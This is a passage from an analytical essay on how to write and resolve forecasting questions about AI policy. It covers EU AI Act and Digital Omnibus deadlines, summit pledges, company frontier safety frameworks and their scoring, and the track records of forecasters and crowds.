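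Secondary sources can confuse the draft guidelines with the final text. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes 2 February as the deadline for the *draft* guidelines. A resolver who relied on it would treat the Commission as having delivered in May, when under Article 6(5) the guidelines would still be outstanding.

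The standards are further behind. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these detailed technical documents at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. According to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it set a new deadline of August 2025, which the standards bodies also missed. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

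A question on whether the standards bodies will deliver "on time" must specify which of these two dates applies and what counts as delivery. CEN and CENELEC can make a standard available before the Official Journal lists it, but only the listing gives companies the legal benefit. The drafting is also hard for outsiders to follow. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more openness in how these bodies write the AI standards (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

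The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) appeared 53 days before the transparency duties that the code supports began to apply. The general-purpose code was published 23 days before its duties applied. These codes are voluntary and the Commission organises their drafting, whereas standards need agreement within bodies it doesn't run. That may partly explain why the codes went better than the standards, though two codes are little evidence.

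None of the three dated deliverables was on time, and one arrived within 180 days. With the same correction applied to OMB's record, the next deliverable has a 20% chance of being on time and a 40% chance of arriving within 180 days. Both figures are probably too low for a routine Commission document, because these three are well known partly for being late.

### How the Digital Omnibus moved the dates

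The Act's high-risk rules cover two groups of systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as AI that assists in robotic surgery. The rules for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I systems a year later. By late 2025 it was clear that the standards and guidelines would not be ready in time.

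In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches* (2026), the proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with final dates as a backstop. A question about when the rules would apply would have had the same problem as one about the US communications regulator's deadline, which depended on another agency's list. Lawmakers removed the link, and the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its preamble lists late standards, late guidance and slow appointment of national authorities as the reasons for the delay.

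The postponement nearly came too late. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed about the Annex I products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The presidents signed it on 8 July, and the Official Journal of the European Union published it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July. The law took effect on 27 July, the third day after publication.

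The AI Act had moved much more slowly, taking 52 days to get from the Council's vote to publication and another 20 to enter into force. At that pace, the Omnibus would have been published on 20 August and entered into force on 9 September, and the Annex III rules would have applied for more than five weeks from 2 August. Lawmakers shortened the wait after publication to three days for this reason, writing that the Act's general application was "imminent". A forecaster who was asked in June whether the rules would apply on 2 August had to estimate how quickly the EU would complete its final formalities, as well as the outcome of the votes, which by then were fairly safe.

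Many readers treated the postponement as final before it became law. In May, William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) said the Omnibus "has postponed" the rules, about two months before it became law. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) described the new dates in the same draft guidelines as only proposed. Official pages can also be wrong. The European Parliament's timeline dates the adoption of the Omnibus to 29 May 2026, but the law gives 29 June for the Council's decision. A question on whether the EU would adopt the Omnibus before 1 June would resolve Yes based on the timeline and No based on the law.

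Parliament also voted on the Omnibus twice, as it had on the AI Act. It adopted amendments on 26 March, then replaced them with its position of 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). The question "Will Parliament adopt the Omnibus before 1 April?" could therefore arguably resolve as yes or no.

### When the law changes "the deadline"

Suppose that in January 2026 a platform had asked, "Will the Commission publish its high-risk guidelines before the high-risk rules apply?" The answer matters because companies need the guidelines before the rules bind them. The question would also have looked precise, since the Act gave a definite date at the time. The table shows how the question stood on 5 December 2026.

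| "Before the high-risk rules apply" means | Last day | Answer on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the date in the law when the question opened | 1 August 2026 | No, unless a draft counts |
| Before the amended date for Annex III systems | 1 December 2027 | Still open |
| Before the amended date for Annex I systems | 1 August 2028 | Still open |

A forecaster in January also had to estimate whether lawmakers would move the date. Take three invented figures: a 60% chance of a postponement in time, a 25% chance of final guidelines by August 2026, and an 85% chance of them by December 2027. If the question follows the amended date, the chance of a Yes is

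0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.10 + 0.51 = 61%

With a fixed date of 2 August 2026, the probability of Yes is 25%. Each ten-point increase in the chance of a postponement adds six points to the 61%, even if nothing has changed at the Commission. The calculation also treats the two events as independent, but lawmakers postponed the rules partly because guidance was late. The Commission's delay therefore made extra time more likely, so a question written this way can resolve Yes because the deliverable was late.

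The Omnibus explicitly exempted Article 6(5) when it moved the other high-risk deadlines, so the Commission's legal deadline for the guidelines is still 2 February 2026. The question "Will the Commission meet its deadline for the high-risk guidelines?" therefore resolved No in February, and the amendment didn't reopen it. Question writers need to specify whose deadline they mean, because an amendment can move the deadline for companies without moving the regulator's.

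A version that survives such changes asks about a calendar date: "Will the European Commission adopt final guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems before 1 July 2027?" The criteria could read:

- The question resolves Yes if, before 00:00 Brussels time on 1 July 2027, the Commission formally adopts guidelines on how to tell whether an AI system is high-risk under Article 6 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.
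- The adopted text must be on the Commission's website or in the Official Journal by 15 July 2027, without the label "draft". Approval of the content with formal adoption to follow does not count.
- Changes to any date in the Act do not affect this question. If lawmakers renumber or replace Article 6, guidelines under the new provision count. If they abolish the duty and no guidelines follow, the question resolves No.
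- The resolver checks both places on 15 July 2027. If neither settles the matter, a written answer from the AI Office does.

A deadline of 1 July 2027 keeps the purpose of the original question, because companies would still have five months before the Annex III rules apply. Both OMB memoranda that began as public drafts became final within ten months. If the Commission took as long as the slower one, it would finish in March 2027. Two out of two gives a base rate of 75% after the correction for small samples. A slightly lower estimate of about 70% seems reasonable, because the postponement has removed the pressure to finish.

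Another postponement deserves its own question: "Will a law that moves the start of the Annex III rules to a date after 2 December 2027 enter into force before that date?" The test is entry into force because in 2026 only that stage changed anyone's duties. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argued that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU had only gained time. If most of the standards are still missing in mid-2027, lawmakers will face the same problem as in 2026, so forecasters have some reason to take another delay seriously. However, the preamble states an intention to avoid further delays and urges the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time.

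### Other changes a question has to survive

An amendment can make the event a question asks about impossible. The original Act let the Commission approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. The Omnibus abolished that power on the grounds that the codes have limited legal effect and approval wasn't strictly necessary. A question such as "Will the Commission approve the general-purpose code by implementing act before 2028?" can now only resolve No, unless lawmakers restore the power. If the resolution criteria don't cover this case, resolving No is better than annulling the question, as with revoked US orders.

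An amendment can also split one deadline into two. The duty to mark AI-generated content applied from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December. If a question asked whether "AI companies" would have to mark their output by September 2026, the answer would be yes for new systems and no for older ones. The Omnibus also added a ninth banned practice to the Act's original eight. The new ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December, so a question about "the prohibited practices" should give the date of the version it refers to.

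The same law creates new deadlines for the Commission, which are good material for questions:

| Task | Due |
|---|---|
| Publish guidelines on how the Act fits with existing product safety laws | 1 August 2027 |
| Adopt rules that limit duties which those laws already cover | 2 August 2027 |
| Publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale | 2 September 2027 |

The rules due on 2 August 2027 are delegated acts, which the Commission adopts alone but Parliament or the Council can block. Either institution has three months to object and can extend the period by another three. If the Commission adopts the rules on the last permitted day, they would normally enter into force in November 2027 at the earliest, or in February 2028 after an extension. "Will the Commission adopt the rules by 2 August 2027?" and "Will the rules be in force by the end of 2027?" can therefore have different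 answers even if the Commission is on time. The Commission's record so far suggests an initial estimate of 20% to 40% for adoption on time. The chance of entry into force by the end of the year depends on how late the Commission is. Rules adopted after September would enter into force in 2027 only if both institutions said early that they would not object, because the three months would not otherwise end before January.

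## Summit pledges and company safety commitments

International summits lack the formal stages of EU lawmaking and usually end in joint statements. No court enforces the pledges that companies sign there. The writer of a question about such a pledge often has to set the deadline, define the terms and choose who judges whether the pledge was kept.

### Two questions from the first AI summit

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Metaculus question *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit* asked whether these institutions would "make concrete and meaningful commitments to advance AI safety". It drew 43 forecasters and resolved No.

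The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reported that the summit produced a consensus statement, a new expert panel to study AI risks, and an agreement to meet again in six months. It also reported that the UK, the US and Singapore had announced national AI safety institutes. Other observers used the question's own adjectives. TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* has "meaningful" in its headline, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* credits the summits with an "ability to secure concrete commitments from governments and industry". Neither contradicts the No outright, because TIME was describing progress and the other source was also assessing later summits. But someone who saw only the question and its answer would think less of Bletchley than these observers did.

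The words "concrete" and "meaningful" can also favor different commitments. If a concrete commitment says who will do what by when, the best example is the agreement to meet again. Governments kept that commitment, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that the second summit took place in South Korea six months later. But few people would call a promise to hold a meeting a meaningful step for AI safety. The joint statement was arguably more meaningful, since China signed it and then stayed out of the Seoul declaration, but it mostly records shared concerns. The national institutes come closest to being both concrete and meaningful. Whether they count depends on another ambiguity in the headline, which asks about commitments by participating institutions but doesn't say that they must be made at the summit.

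The question belonged to a series that Metaculus ran with the Effective Institutions Project, a group that advises on how important institutions make decisions. The series drew its questions from the project's newsletter, according to Metaculus' *Effective Institutions Project* (2023). "Concrete and meaningful" is a reasonable phrase in a newsletter, where the surrounding argument explains it, but a headline lacks that context. A usable version would have asked whether at least two participating governments would announce, before 1 January 2024, a public body to test AI models.

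A second question in the series, *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies* (RyanBeck, 2023), asked how many of the developers with policies published before the UK summit would, before 2025, "express an intent to abide by" the G7's code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Only 15 people made forecasts. By the close, the Metaculus forecast was 99% that the answer would be one developer, and the question resolved that way.

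The resolver had to decide which verbs express an intent to abide by the G7 code. Anthropic wrote in its *Policy Recap Q4 2023* that it "supports" the code, which "will inform" its practices. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* is warmer in tone, but its title also makes no promise. A lenient resolver could count Anthropic's wording, while a strict one would want the word "follow" or "comply". Metaculus' own guidelines discourage this kind of question about wording.

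A better test became available 38 days after the question closed. On 7 February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a framework through which companies report what they do to apply the code (OECD's *Launch of the framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima Code*). Whether a named company has filed a report by a given date is much easier to settle than whether it has expressed an intent, though the report may have little substance.

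### Counting the Seoul frameworks

Companies promised more at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Each signatory agreed to publish, by the next summit, a safety framework explaining how it will evaluate and manage severe risks. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

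Signatories must also set thresholds at which risks become intolerable, and they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The commitments therefore give a question writer a named deliverable, a deadline and some required content, which is much more than Bletchley offered.

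What counts as a framework is still unclear. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 signatories that have published one and six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are borderline. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. The paper on China counts eight of the 20 signatories as failures, which matches METR's list only if both borderline companies are counted as failures.

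METR's comparison of the 12 frameworks makes stricter counts possible, because it records which elements each one contains.

| What counts as keeping the promise | Signatories | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing any framework or summary, including IBM's and Samsung's | 14 | 70% |
| Publishing a framework on METR's list | 12 | 60% |
| The framework sets capability thresholds | 9 | 45% |
| It also has conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 | 30% |

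The six companies in the last row are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI had thresholds and conditions for halting deployment but not development, and Magic had them for halting development but not deployment. "Will most signatories publish a safety framework?" resolves Yes under the first two readings and No under the other two. The strictest reading is the closest to the text the companies signed.

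As with the FTC's policy statement, the answer also depends on whether drafts count. xAI had only a draft in February 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that the final version, released in August 2025, dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. If drafts counted, xAI would have met the deadline with a stronger document than the one it eventually adopted.

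Nine days after the deadline, a watchdog, the Midas Project, applied a much stricter test. It said in a press release, reproduced in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to live up to every component of the promise. Meta passes METR's strictest count above, so the two organisations disagree about Meta even though its document is public.

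The list of signatories can change too. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that new names joined the page on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. A question should therefore specify the signatories as of its opening date. It should also avoid relying on databases designed for legislation. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a collection of AI laws and policies, describes the pledge as proposed but "not yet enacted", although the companies had already agreed to it and no legislature will enact it.

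### After the deadline

Few companies that missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework published one later. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in May 2025, and METR still counted 12 in December. The chance that the US budget office would deliver its guidance also fell sharply once a document was more than a month late. In May, a forecaster should have given a low probability to the number of published frameworks reaching 15 by the end of the year.

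New laws have since made a published framework weaker evidence of a company's goodwill. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must supply a framework to the AI Office, which is different from publishing it. The question "Will Mistral have a framework?" could therefore resolve either Yes or No if the company had sent one to the AI Office without publishing it.

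A question about whether a company's safety framework still contains a promise should also name the document and the date. Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 while keeping its older Responsible Scaling Policy, then replaced that policy with a third version in February 2026, so "Anthropic's safety framework" could refer to more than one text.

Several companies then weakened their frameworks. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported the latest grades from expert reviewers convened by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds. All four are among the six companies that passed the strictest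 count above. If no other framework changed, between two and six signatories would still pass it, depending on how many of the four removed the commitment rather than weakening it.

A question that asked only whether these companies had published a framework would still resolve Yes for all four. Question writers who care about the promise to stop should ask about that clause and have the resolver check an archived copy from the resolution date. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish change logs that explain revisions, because without them outsiders struggle to tell a sensible revision from a retreat from a commitment.

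### Scoring the White House commitments

Some pledges are too broad to check by counting documents. In July 2023, seven AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House, on subjects from testing models to researching risks to society. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the text, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", for example, and people would dispute the answer to a yes/no question about whether they had done so.

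Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies against a rubric written in advance. They divided the pledge's eight commitments into 30 indicators and gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A 1 meant that the company's own public documents showed it had done what the indicator required. The researchers gathered documents up to 31 December 2024, supplementing their own search with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them scored every item separately, with a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

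| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' mean score was 53%. Those that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers think the first group scored higher because the commitments already suited its business better.

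Scores varied even more between commitments. The average was 92% for marking AI-made audio and images, 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The four indicators on sharing information with governments and other companies averaged 53%.

The score for marking content is high in large part because half of the 16 companies did not make audio or visual models and so satisfied those indicators automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. A question that resolves to the average watermarking score would therefore partly measure how many signatories had no relevant product.

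Like the Stanford tracker of Biden's order, the low score for model weights reflects only what outsiders could verify. The scores therefore favour companies that publish a lot, even though companies had promised public reporting under just one of the eight commitments.

Some indicators were still vague after the researchers split them up. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, while noting that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child exploitation. They credited any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Subtracting points for contradictory conduct would have been equally defensible and would have given lower scores.

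The total also depends on which models the pledge is taken to cover. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company that never surpassed GPT-4 could argue that the July text never applied to it. The researchers avoided this problem by scoring each company's flagship model.

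Anyone who uses a published score to resolve a question should also check its arithmetic. The paper gives the average score for model weights as 17% in its summary but 22.9% in its results. The company scores show that 17% is correct. Eleven companies got nothing, three got two points out of three, and the other two must have got one point each, since they scored above zero but below the leaders. That is 8 points out of 48, or 17%. A question asking whether the average was above 20% would have resolved no based on the summary and yes based on the results.

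### How far two scorers agree

The two scorers initially gave the same mark on 363 of the 480 items (75.6%), which the paper calls substantial agreement. Two people awarding points at random, at the final rate of 53%, would agree about half the time, so the scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. They disagreed on the other 117 items, about seven per company. Successive scores among the top four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft) differed by only one indicator, so their order could easily have been different.

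Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used a finer scale, giving each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One researcher scored three of the four subject areas and another scored the fourth, then two more checked the results for consistency. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, the median was 18% and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

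The fine scale allows partial credit for partly met commitments but gives scorers more to disagree about. If the criteria counted equally, moving one criterion from 25% to 50% would add 0.4 points to a company's total. Three such changes would add more than a point, about as much as the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. A question on which of the two will score higher next time therefore has close to even odds unless one of them rewrites its framework.

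Different rubrics also rank the same companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the companies' frameworks promise, and Google DeepMind's relies more than Meta's on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also looked at research and at documents about particular models. A question such as "Will Meta outperform Google DeepMind on safety?" therefore has to name the rubric and its version to be resolvable.

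Neither rubric shows that a company kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety document it had promised in its framework. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. That doesn't invalidate the score, but question writers would do well to choose scorers who had no part in the work they are judging.

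### How researchers score governments

Political scientists were working out how to judge whether summit pledges had been kept long before summits took up AI. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks what each member has done about selected promises by the time of the next summit. It gives a member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure, and a sister group uses the same scale for the G20. The cut-off date is useful because many summit promises set no deadline.

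The groups usually convert the average into a percentage, which is easy to misread. Suppose four of seven members comply fully, two partly and one not at all. The average is (4 + 0 − 1) ÷ 7 = 0.43, which becomes 71% on a scale where −1 is 0% and +1 is 100%. But only 57% of the members complied fully, and the score would be 50% if all seven had complied partly. Forecasters who write questions that resolve to a compliance score should explain that it is not the share of members that complied.

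Independent reviewers for the Open Government Partnership, an alliance whose members publish action plans for more transparent government, assess whether a commitment is verifiable as written and later rate how far the government has completed it, in four steps from "not started" to "complete". The G7 scale combines these two judgements. Reviewers can make the first assessment before anyone knows the outcome, so they cannot call a promise too vague merely because a government broke it. Forecasting platforms could similarly have someone other than the question's author rate a pledge's wording before the question opens. The phrase "concrete and meaningful commitments" would probably have been rated too vague.

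### Panels of experts

A panel can settle questions for which nobody has written a rubric. In 2019 Parallel Forecast, a small forecasting organisation, set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteer researchers who would resolve hard questions about AI. The organisers planned for at least five members with technical training, from different organisations and fields. Members would meet about once a quarter, publicly pledge to answer in good faith, and decide yes/no questions by majority vote without having to give reasons.

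The founders had four kinds of question in mind. One was counterfactual, such as whether anyone could have built a superhuman program for the board game Othello by 2020 that learned only by playing itself. The answer may be yes even if nobody tried, but a question about whether anyone had built one would then resolve No. The other three kinds asked whether results on two different tests were comparable, what a term such as "hard-coded domain knowledge" covers, and how promising a line of research looks. The last two closely resemble policy questions, such as what counts as a framework and whether a commitment is meaningful.

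A later list of questions commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, *AI safety forecasting questions*, relies heavily on such a council. For example, the council would determine how much the Chinese government spends on training AI models between 2024 and 2040, because the government probably won't disclose the figure. But for a question about the extinction risk from a very large training run, the list notes that a council would not necessarily have more information than the forecasters. A panel can interpret vague words better than a crowd of strangers can, but it has no access to information that a ministry or company keeps private.

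Auditors with access to a company could resolve questions about its conduct that scoring public documents can't settle. The 2025 paper on third-party compliance reviews proposes that outsiders inspect whether a company follows its own framework, and reports that Anthropic and G42 have committed to commission such reviews. But the company commissions the reviewer, and a question needs to specify how it resolves if the review never appears or the company keeps it private.

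Who appoints a panel can also affect forecasts of its grades. In the announcement of the July 2026 grades, the chair of the Future of Life Institute wrote that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The reviewers may have been fair, but a forecaster who expects them to share that view will predict lower grades. The grades also combine many subjects. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the same round in which reviewers criticised it for weakening its pause commitment, so an overall rank would be a poor way to resolve a question about that commitment.

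### Forecasting the judges

The main objection to rubrics and panels is that forecasters end up predicting the judges. One Manifold question, *Will AI xrisk seem to be handled seriously* by the end of 2026, comes with its author's warning that it will resolve "in opinionated ways" and a list of some conditions that a Yes would probably need. It stood at 23% in Mantic's copy, and nobody can tell how much of that reflects doubt about AI companies rather than doubt about the author.

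The White House scores allow a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose each indicator has one right answer, and each scorer finds it independently with the same probability q. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.756, which gives q ≈ 0.86

When one such person is the judge, even a forecaster who knows exactly what a company has done should forecast 86% rather than 100%. The expected Brier score is 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.12, which is worse than the 0.107 that Metaculus reports for its model on all questions that resolved in 2021. All of this expected error comes from uncertainty about the judge's decision, which larger panels reduce.

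| Judges, deciding by majority | Chance that the verdict is right | Best expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.02 |

These figures are too optimistic for larger panels, because judges who read the same vague sentence tend to make the same mistake. If the wording has no settled meaning, there is no right answer, and adding judges only shows how people like them interpret it. The calculation therefore supports using panels to apply a clear standard to messy evidence more than to decide what "meaningful" means.

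Precedents also help forecasters by showing how a panel interprets terms. The Resolution Council planned to publish its verdicts in a shared dictionary for this purpose. A platform could go further and have its panel score a few past cases in public before a question opens. For a question about the next summit, the panel might first judge the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

Replacing judges with a mechanical count does not remove the difficulty. Another Manifold question, *Will the AI Safety summit in France of 2025 weaken AI safety commitments*, resolves Yes if at least as many commitments and proposals are cancelled as are added. All of them count equally, so one abandoned proposal offsets one binding new promise. If the summit cancels nothing and adds nothing, the rule still gives Yes, although nothing has weakened. The question's author added an exception based on how the most-read press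 article portrays safety work, so the resolution can still depend on a journalist's judgement.

### Choosing a method

A yes/no test works better when a pledge calls for one document or act that leaves a public record. Scoring is worth the extra work when a pledge has many parts or applies to many companies, or when partial delivery is likely and a No would hide it. A panel is justified when the evidence needs interpretation and the question matters enough to pay several people to judge it. Combining the three often works best. The panel only applies a short list of yes/no tests, and the answer is a number.

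The Seoul pledge suits this approach: "How many of the companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by 1 January 2027 will have a qualifying safety framework on their website on 1 January 2028?" The criteria could read:

- A framework qualifies if it names at least one capability or level of risk that triggers stricter safeguards, and states that above this level the company will neither release a model nor continue to develop it until those safeguards are in place.
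- Wording such as "may" or "may consider" does not satisfy the second condition. Nor does a promise that lapses if competitors behave differently.
- A single document must meet every condition. Drafts do not count, and a company that has closed or removed its framework counts as having none.
- Three people, named before the question opens and with no ties to any signatory, score archived copies separately. The majority decides each case, and they publish their scores with the passages they relied on by 1 February 2028.

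The panel needs archived copies because companies can revise their frameworks while it is working. Excluding discretionary wording makes the test stricter than METR's, which records whether an element is present. Six signatories had the required elements in December 2025, and four of those have since weakened or dropped their promise to pause, so about three would be a reasonable first estimate. A forecaster should assign some probability to zero, since Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use discretionary language in their passages on stopping development.

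## What superforecasters, crowds and markets have got right on policy

Superforecasters, online crowds, prediction markets and, more recently, AI systems all have public track records, and most of them are good. But those records come mainly from questions about elections, conflicts, economic figures and technical benchmarks. Very few scored questions have been about whether a government or company did what it had promised.

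### The US intelligence tournaments

The best-known record comes from a forecasting competition that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA funded five university groups and set them 100 to 150 questions a year, according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). The questions resembled those that intelligence analysts work on every day, such as whether navies would clash in the South China Sea or whether the gap between Spanish and German bond yields would widen. The groups could use any method, and the group with the best Brier score won.

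The Good Judgment Project won in all four years. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), written partly by people who belonged to the project, describes how. The project recruited volunteers from around the world, called the most accurate 2% each year "superforecasters", and had them work together. Training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year, and people in teams of 10 to 15 did better than people working alone.

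The project then combined the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records. It also moved the average further from 50%, for example from 70% to 90%, because people who each hold different evidence know more together than their average forecast reflects. Superforecaster teams didn't need this adjustment because they had already shared what they knew. The researchers later traced more than half of the improvement from training, teamwork and elite teams to less noise, meaning less random scatter in people's judgements. A base rate reduces noise in a similar way, because everyone starts from the same number.

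### How far the lead over experts holds

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the consultancy Arb (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), calls it a common misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by about 30%. The claim goes back to a Washington Post column of November 2013.

The study behind the debate covered 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. Seth Goldstein, who managed the IARPA programme, and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with those of a prediction market in which the analysts traded. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirm that this method pooled ordinary forecasters with superforecasters. There are no data comparing superforecasters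 alone with the analysts.

Some of the lead also came from how the project combined its forecasts. The volunteers did about as well as the analysts when they traded in their own market, but a simple average of their forecasts did notably worse. The researchers also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it. The study is therefore good evidence for careful pooling but weaker evidence that talented amateurs know more than professionals. Arb's reviewers found few other direct tests. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally, and in an unpublished study forecasters had an advantage of about 3%.

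In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts had nearly identical scores, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individually, though, they failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

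Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. The same error can affect forecasts on questions about company safety frameworks. Duties in these frameworks often start when a model reaches a stated capability, so a forecaster who underestimates AI progress will expect them to start later than they do.

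The closest scored record on a new government's conduct comes from a smaller project. *We asked 200 people to predict American history in 2017* (Moore, 2018) compared forecasts that three groups made before President Trump's first term began. The forecasts covered specific events, such as whether immigration officers would remove 500,000 people from the country. Of the 30 events the organisers could settle for 2017, only two happened, and both concerned the president's approval rating. On a score based on the logarithm of the probabilities, superforecasters had a median of 95.47%, a group of interested acquaintances 87.3%, and paid online workers 84.68%.

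The online workers lost points mainly by giving unlikely events too much probability. Someone who knew nothing about politics and gave all 30 events 5% would have had a Brier score of 0.06, far better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. A low score on questions about dramatic policy changes may therefore show only that the forecaster knew most such changes don't happen within a year.

### Crowds on technology policy

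The RAND Forecasting Initiative specialises in questions of this kind. It began as CSET-Foretell, a project of a Georgetown University research centre, and later ran under the name INFER. In its early days, a team that included one of Arb's reviewers finished with a relative Brier score four times better than that of the platform's "top forecasters" team, which shows how hard it is to pick good forecasters in advance.

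One of the platform's questions from 2025 is close to an implementation question. It asked whether the US would "implement" any new or broader export rules for advanced AI chips, remote use of AI computing power, or the weights of AI models. Under the RAND Forecasting Initiative's definition, the controls needed an effective date between 1 May and 31 December 2025, so an announcement alone or a rule starting in 2026 would not count.

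RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that the crowd's forecast was about 55% in early May and 10% in December, three weeks before the deadline. If the answer was No, the May forecast had a Brier score of 0.30 and the December forecast 0.01. A platform can therefore report very different accuracy for the same crowd, depending on whether it scores the last forecast or averages over the question's life.

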